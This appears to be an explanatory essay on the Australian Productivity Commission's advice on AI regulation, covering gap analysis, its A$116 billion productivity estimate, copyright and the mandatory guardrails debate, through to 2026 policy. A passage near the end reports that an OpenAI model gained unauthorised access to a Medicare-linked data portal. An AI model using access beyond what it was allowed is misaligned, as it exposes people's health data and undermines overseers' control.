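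In the Commission's view, governments should only then consider whether they need a new law. If existing law covers the harm, they should leave that law as it is or enforce it better. If it leaves a gap, they should clarify or amend it. They should write a new law only if its benefits exceed its costs, and make it technology-neutral if possible. The Commission called technology-specific rules a "last resort" because they go out of date quickly, and it wanted any such rules to lapse after a set period, such as five years, unless a review supported them.

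One of its examples, from discussions of the European Union's AI Act, is that a company might use AI to produce inaudible sounds that keep truck drivers going for too long. The Commission considered this problem solved because Australia already limits driving hours. That reasoning works if the only harm is too many hours at the wheel, but less well if the sounds harm or manipulate drivers within the legal limit. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on describing the harm correctly at the start.

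The Commission advised patience with general-purpose models because nobody could foresee all their uses and early rules might prevent good ones. The paper excluded artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, because it did not yet exist. Patience makes sense for harms that courts can reverse or compensate, but it is riskier for harms that spread quickly. The Commission acknowledged that AI could do damage at a speed and scale that would be difficult to stop.

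Some firms had avoided risky uses of AI because they wanted to keep customers' trust, but the Commission expected this restraint to weaken as new competitors looked for an advantage. It also warned that established companies could use voluntary codes to delay proper regulation.

### Australia as a "regulation taker"

The Commission thought Australia would be, "to some extent", a regulation taker in AI, meaning that it would have to accept rules set by larger markets. Australia imports most of its AI, and its own developers want to sell abroad, so foreign and local developers already have to satisfy those markets' rules. If Australia made stricter or even just different rules for the design of models, some developers might not bother to sell there. Weaker rules would change little, because developers would still build for Europe or the United States. The Commission suggested accepting foreign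 standards, so that a product approved in the European Union could also count as approved in Australia.

This is a good argument against unusual Australian rules on how companies build models. It is much weaker for rules on how an Australian bank or hospital uses them, since neither can easily move its customers or patients overseas. There was also little foreign regulation for Australia to adopt in January 2024. The European Union had yet to adopt its AI Act, the United States relied mainly on guidelines, and the Commission saw very little international agreement.

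Accepting foreign standards also fits awkwardly with the Commission's dislike of AI-specific regulation. The European Union was the large market closest to passing a comprehensive AI law, and by accepting its standards Australia would adopt the results of the kind of law the Commission did not want at home. The Commission answered that Australia could recognise those standards without writing a similar law, and should argue for better ones in international meetings. This would save businesses from meeting two sets of rules, but Australians would depend on foreign regulators for much of their protection.

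### Two submissions in 2024

The Commission took these arguments to Parliament in May in its submission, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). It said AI could help with labour shortages and with slow productivity growth in services, which employ about 90% of Australian workers. It had no estimate of the economic gains of its own and quoted one of up to A$115 billion by 2030 from Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, which both stand to benefit from a high estimate. The Commission's own 2025 figure is almost identical, but it covers a decade and comes from separate work.

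Its most original point was that governments should make AI more trustworthy rather than try to raise public trust for its own sake. Only 34% of Australians said they trusted AI, but the Commission thought distrust could be sensible and could push companies to make safer products.

The submission also applied the test for new laws to software that advises doctors but leaves the decision to them. Such software is usually exempt from approval by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical products. AI makes the advice more persuasive and harder to check, so a doctor may accept it too readily. The Commission suggested reviewing the exemption, then clarifying it or issuing guidance if necessary, and changing the regulator's existing rules if that was not enough. It preferred all of these steps to a separate law on medical AI.

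In September 2024 the Government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and three ways to impose them. It could amend the laws for each field, pass a framework law to set common definitions and amend existing laws to match, or pass a new AI Act for the whole economy. The Productivity Commission rejected the AI Act in its October reply, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). It expected regulators to overlap under such an Act, and doubted that a court's reading of the Act in a competition case would make sense in a hospital.

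The Government's paper had noted that regulators might neglect AI if they lacked money, expertise or time. The Commission replied that governments could fix this by giving regulators more resources. This is true, but the case for relying on existing law then depends on budgets that the Commission does not control. The Commission saw advantages in amending the laws field by field and was willing to consider the framework law if it proved more consistent and easier to change. At this stage it was still advising the Government on how to introduce the guardrails, and it did not call for a pause until 2025.

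## The 2025 inquiry's position on AI regulation and the response to it

Before the 2025 inquiry, the Commission had a method for deciding when AI needs a new law. King and Abramson turned it into two formal recommendations and added an economic argument for following them.

Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Technology-neutral regulation targets a harm whatever tool causes it. A ban on discriminating against job applicants, for example, covers both a manager who reads the applications and one who has software rank them. AI-specific regulation applies because somebody is using AI, and it can cover the whole economy, as the European Union's AI Act does, or a single use.

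The Productivity Commission prefers technology-neutral rules because they last longer and leave no loophole for people who cause the same harm by other means. It accepts that such rules are sometimes inadequate. For instance, Australia requires imported car models to meet detailed design rules because general law would not deal well enough with design defects.

### Looking for gaps

A gap analysis is a review of whether existing law covers the added risk that AI brings to a particular field. The agency or regulator responsible for that field conducts the review, using much the same questions as in the Commission's 2024 test for new laws.

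The Commission's template is a review of medical-device law by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). After consulting the public, the TGA found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, but was unsure how terms such as "manufacturer" and "sponsor" applied. If a hospital adapts a general-purpose AI model to read scans, for example, the manufacturer, which has legal duties, could be the hospital, the model's developer or a software company in between.

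Many of the TGA's findings called only for further review. The Commission still described the work as "particularly rigorous", though it wanted later reviews to be clearer about which risks need fixing, what kind of change would fix them and who should act next. If this is the best example so far, gap analysis may be a slow way to reach a decision.

The Commission described four kinds of gap and how it would deal with each.

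| Gap | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common | Sexual deepfakes, which used to be difficult and costly to make | Pass a technology-neutral law, as Parliament did in 2024 when it banned sharing sexual images without consent, whether real or fake |
| A law may not apply when AI is involved | The meaning of "manufacturer" in consumer law | Clarify the wording |
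| The law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely | Fraud | Improve enforcement or raise penalties, and consider AI-specific law if that fails |
| The law applies, but AI makes it harder to prove who is liable | An injury in which nobody can trace the model's part | Find a solution for each field |

Recommendation 1.1 is that the Government should finish, publish and act on the reviews already under way, and start any missing ones immediately. Recommendation 1.2 is that it should consider AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, for particular uses of AI where it cannot adapt existing law sufficiently and technology-neutral rules would be impractical or too weak.

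### How the Commission reached A$116 billion

The case for caution about new rules depends partly on how much Australia could lose by deterring AI. Published estimates of AI's effect on multifactor productivity over a decade range from 0.5% to 13%. The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the Productivity Commission got its own figure by revising two of his assumptions.

Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy that AI will affect by the productivity gain in that share. He assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those, so it would affect 4.6% of economic activity. An 11.5% gain there would raise productivity across the economy by 0.53%.

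The Commission kept the 20% but raised the share of tasks for which AI would be profitable from 23% to 70%. The 23% came from research on whether individual firms could profitably automate visual tasks at 2022 computing prices. Those prices have been falling by about 22% a year, and most firms can buy a finished product instead of building their own. The Commission assumed that half of AI use would involve custom systems, profitable for 50% of tasks, and half would involve ready-made ones, profitable for 90%. The average is 70%, so AI would affect 20% × 70% = 14% of economic activity.

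Its other change concerned the gain on each task. Both estimates start from a 21.5% saving in labour. Acemoglu multiplied this by labour's share of income, about 53%, because he assumed that AI saves no capital. The Commission pointed out that a programmer who works faster also gets more from her laptop and office. It assumed that half of AI use saves both labour and capital, and half saves only labour:

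½ × 21.5% + ½ × (53% × 21.5%) = 16.4%

Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives the Commission's 2.3%. The Commission divided this by labour's 53% share of income to convert it to labour productivity, which gives 4.3%. That is worth A$116 billion in 2023–24 prices, or about A$4,400 per person. A multifactor gain of 0.5% would be worth about A$26 billion. Both amounts are extra output in a single year after the gains have been made, since A$116 billion is about 4.3% of Australia's annual GDP.

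Most of the disagreement with Acemoglu is about adoption. Changing only his adoption figure would give about 1.6%, compared with less than 0.8% from changing only his gain per task. The result depends heavily on the even split between custom and ready-made systems, which is a guess. The 21.5% figure is probably too low now, because most of the research behind it tested early models.

The A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI is worth, and the Commission said it could not directly estimate the effect of its proposed AI reforms. By its formula, a law that cut adoption by a tenth would cost about A$12 billion a year, but nobody has shown how much, if at all, the mandatory guardrails would have reduced adoption.

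The Commission also did not put a dollar value on AI's harms. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) complained that the interim report gave one only for the benefits. They suggested that AI could add around A$500 million a year to losses from scams. They also cited Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The Government expected it to save A$1.7 billion, but it led to A$2.4 billion in payouts.

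Robodebt did not use AI, as they acknowledged, and the growth in scams probably has several causes. Even taken at face value, these sums are far below A$116 billion, so counting them would probably not overturn the case for using AI. The sums matter more when judging a particular rule. A rule that prevented A$500 million of fraud a year would be worth having if it cost less than that. The final report's modelling still contains no estimate of harms, which makes this comparison impossible.

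### Are AI's harms new?

The Commission thinks few of the risks from AI are new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI, though AI has made both much cheaper. The Commission therefore wants regulators to focus on how much AI adds to risks that the law already recognises.

The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, thought this approach suited traditional technologies and some kinds of AI, but not the most advanced general-purpose systems. It is hard to predict how these systems' abilities will develop, they have a huge range of uses, and scientists poorly understand how they work. The institute proposed a national scientific body to measure and monitor them and help governments prepare for risks.

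Gap analysis begins with the uses of AI that people can see or expect soon. A regulator can identify those uses for software that reads scans, but this is much harder for a model whose own developer is still finding out what it can do, which is a serious problem for the method. The Commission partly addressed it by proposing that agencies repeat their reviews with help from the Government's new AI Safety Institute, which will test emerging technology and share its findings with regulators. The institute could do much of the monitoring that Gradient wanted, but the Commission would still have ministers wait for a demonstrated gap before writing AI-specific law.

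### Would regulation deter businesses?

The Commission's main evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Compared with American firms, European ones cut their data storage by 26%, and investment in technology ventures fell by 24%. Another study found that half as many new apps entered the market. In one survey, companies with at least 5,000 employees had spent more than US$3 million on average to comply.

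The Productivity Commission admitted that most of this evidence covers only the short term and that firms may have adapted since. Changes in market concentration may explain some of the effects. Many American firms also had to follow the GDPR, so comparing Europe with the United States could understate the damage. A privacy law is partly meant to make companies keep less personal data, so some of the fall in storage may be a success.

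Davis and colleagues objected that the Commission had ignored the harm the GDPR prevented. This objection is sound, since the studies mostly measure what the law cost businesses. Davis and colleagues also pointed to California, which has strict privacy rules and a thriving technology industry. This example is weak, because the industry was dominant long before those rules existed.

Businesses told the inquiry that uncertainty was also a problem. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know what would happen to the mandatory guardrails. Montu, a health company, feared excessive regulation but said that a lack of clear rules "creates risks of its own". These complaints are a reason for the Government to decide. It could have ended some of the uncertainty by either passing or dropping the guardrails, although the Commission expected new laws to create fresh doubts until courts had interpreted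 them.

The Commission was unsure how much policy contributed to Australian businesses' slow adoption of AI. In early 2025, 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those with fewer than five. Both groups faced the same uncertainty about the guardrails, so differences in money and skills probably matter more.

Davis and colleagues argued that good regulation would speed up adoption by making people trust AI, citing a survey in which only 36% of Australians were willing to trust it. The Commission agreed that reliable rules can build trust. But people do use technology they distrust. In a survey of 21 countries, 49% of Australians had used AI in the past year, which was about average.

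The two sides were closer than this suggests. The Human Technology Institute and the e61 Institute, an economic research group, favoured a pragmatic approach that relies on technology-neutral law where possible. They judged this better for productivity than a detailed AI law or a deliberately permissive policy. They expected a permissive policy to give way to sudden interventions once people were hurt.

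Foreign rules offer less guidance than the Commission had hoped in 2024, when it described Australia as a "regulation taker". The Commission reviewed the 38 OECD countries and found that those with broad AI laws, plus the American state of Colorado, produced about 35% of the group's GDP, while places with no AI-specific law in force produced 49%. Foreign protections also do not always reach Australians. Davis and colleagues noted that Meta let its European users refuse to have their data used to train AI, but did not give Australians the same choice because no law required it.

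### The case against the guardrails

The ten mandatory guardrails would have required companies to test models, plan for risks and disclose information about their data, among other things. The Productivity Commission thought the voluntary version was sensible, especially for smaller businesses without formal procedures. But by August 2025, it wanted the Government to pause work on the mandatory version.

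The Commission had three concerns about the proposal. It would have covered all high-risk uses without first requiring a check of whether existing law already dealt with them. It would have treated every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could include everyday tools like ChatGPT and Claude. And it would have regulated companies' procedures instead of the results, so a company could follow every step and still cause harm.

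Business groups mostly supported the pause. Unions and children's safety organisations were among those who wanted legislation sooner. The Law Council of Australia supported the reviews but had reservations about the pause. Researchers at ADM+S, a university centre that studies automated decisions, argued that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply without a general AI law, because AI systems are so opaque and involve so many companies. The Commission replied that some laws do not have this problem, and that a single answer to such varied liability problems would be too rigid.

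Davis and colleagues proposed a more flexible version. Their framework law would set default definitions and presume that anyone who uses AI to make a decision is legally responsible for the decision's effects, unless they can show otherwise. Other laws could depart from these defaults. They wanted a quick review of the most dangerous gaps at the same time, because checking the whole of Australian law would be "a Herculean task". The Commission's answer was that officials who designed the guardrails before finishing the reviews could not know how the new duties would fit with the old ones.

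That is reasonable if the reviews are quick. Davis and colleagues warned that if the reviews were slow, a crisis might force governments to legislate in a hurry, which tends to produce poor laws.

### Copyright: from an exception to a three-year wait

The Commission used copyright as a case study of a gap that AI opens in existing law. In Australia, a developer needs a licence to copy protected work for training a model, but most training happens overseas, where Australian copyright law does not apply. In its interim report, the Commission asked for comments on a possible exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy material without permission.

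The Government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025, while the inquiry was still running. In December the Productivity Commission called any change to copyright law premature. Developers were already signing licences with news companies and large book publishers, but they could not feasibly do the same with the owners of the hundreds of millions of websites that supply most of the training material for large language models. Courts overseas had also not yet decided how far their countries' copyright exceptions went.

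Recommendation 2.1 is to monitor licensing markets, creators' incomes and foreign court rulings for three years. If the problems remain, the Government could set up an independent review. The Music's *ARIA Welcome Productivity Commission's Data Mining Findings* reported that the recording industry was pleased. The inquiry had received a great many objections from creators, and the Government's decision had made it pointless to recommend an exception. It is hard to tell which influenced the recommendation more.

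This market can change a lot in three years. The internet company Cloudflare gave the inquiry figures comparing how often AI companies' software copies web pages with how many visitors those companies send back. In one year the ratio rose from 6,000:1 to 32,000:1 for Anthropic and from 250:1 to 820:1 for OpenAI. Websites that rely on advertising lose income when fewer people visit, and they also pay to serve pages to the copying software. The Commission acknowledged these losses but thought it too early to know whether creators overall would earn less, partly because many of them also use AI in their work.

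### What the Government did with the advice

The Government released its National AI Plan in December 2025, shortly before King and Abramson delivered their final report. The plan relies on Australia's "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" and moves away from the mandatory guardrails. The final report, in which the Productivity Commission welcomed the plan, came too late to have influenced it.

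The interim report came out four months before the Government's decision and could have influenced it, but the Government was already moving in that direction. Its 2024–25 budget included just under A$40 million over five years for AI policy, including work to clarify and strengthen existing laws. Many business groups wanted the same thing. The Commission may well have made the decision easier to defend, but there is no direct evidence that it changed any minister's mind.

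Ministers also had contrary advice from a Senate committee, whose *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended an economy-wide law for high-risk AI, explicitly including general-purpose models. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026. Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) quotes the response as confirming that the Government was not considering a text and data mining exception.

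Albanese set out the policy in a speech in July 2026. King (2026), in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, called it a landmark. He wrote that the Government would "review and adapt" its laws, set national standards for data centres and establish an Office of AI at the centre of government. King said the Commission strongly supported the review of existing laws, and he thought it naive to try to cover all of AI's harms and benefits in one set of laws. He also opposed paying for an Australian AI model, preferring agreements with similar countries to secure access to foreign models. His praise shows that the Commission and the Government agreed, but it doesn't show that either persuaded the other.

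### After the Medicare breach

King had urged the Government to resist "knee-jerk regulation". In September, OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Government ordered a rapid review.

Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, whose remit included the adequacy of existing laws, according to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*. The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies, and it wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to those models, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI told the committee it would support compulsory reporting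 of similar incidents.

On 10 November Albanese announced a law for all companies operating in Australia that develop frontier AI, the most advanced models. They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents rapidly. White writes in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would also have to carry out risk assessments. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

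The proposal is AI-specific regulation, though much narrower than the guardrails. The Commission could say it fits recommendation 1.2, because the Government found a particular gap and then proposed a law to fill it. Australians had waited about three months to learn of the breach, and a law against hacking does not require developers to submit their models for testing. But the proposal also regulates procedures and singles out the most capable general-purpose models, two features the Commission had disliked in the guardrails. It also came after an emergency, much as Davis and colleagues had predicted.

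The joint committee's final report followed in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supports the safety regulator and proposes a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also calls for companies to pay creators whose work they use to train models, with penalties for companies that do not comply. Less than a year earlier, the Commission had advised monitoring copyright for three years before considering a review.

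Both major parties backed a new way to compensate artists, but the music industry opposed any change to the law, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). The music rights organisation APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work, and said in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* that it wants companies to obtain licences. A payment scheme could either preserve creators' right to refuse or replace it with a fee, so the committee's exact wording matters to anyone with a stake in the outcome. None of the committee's recommendations is law yet.
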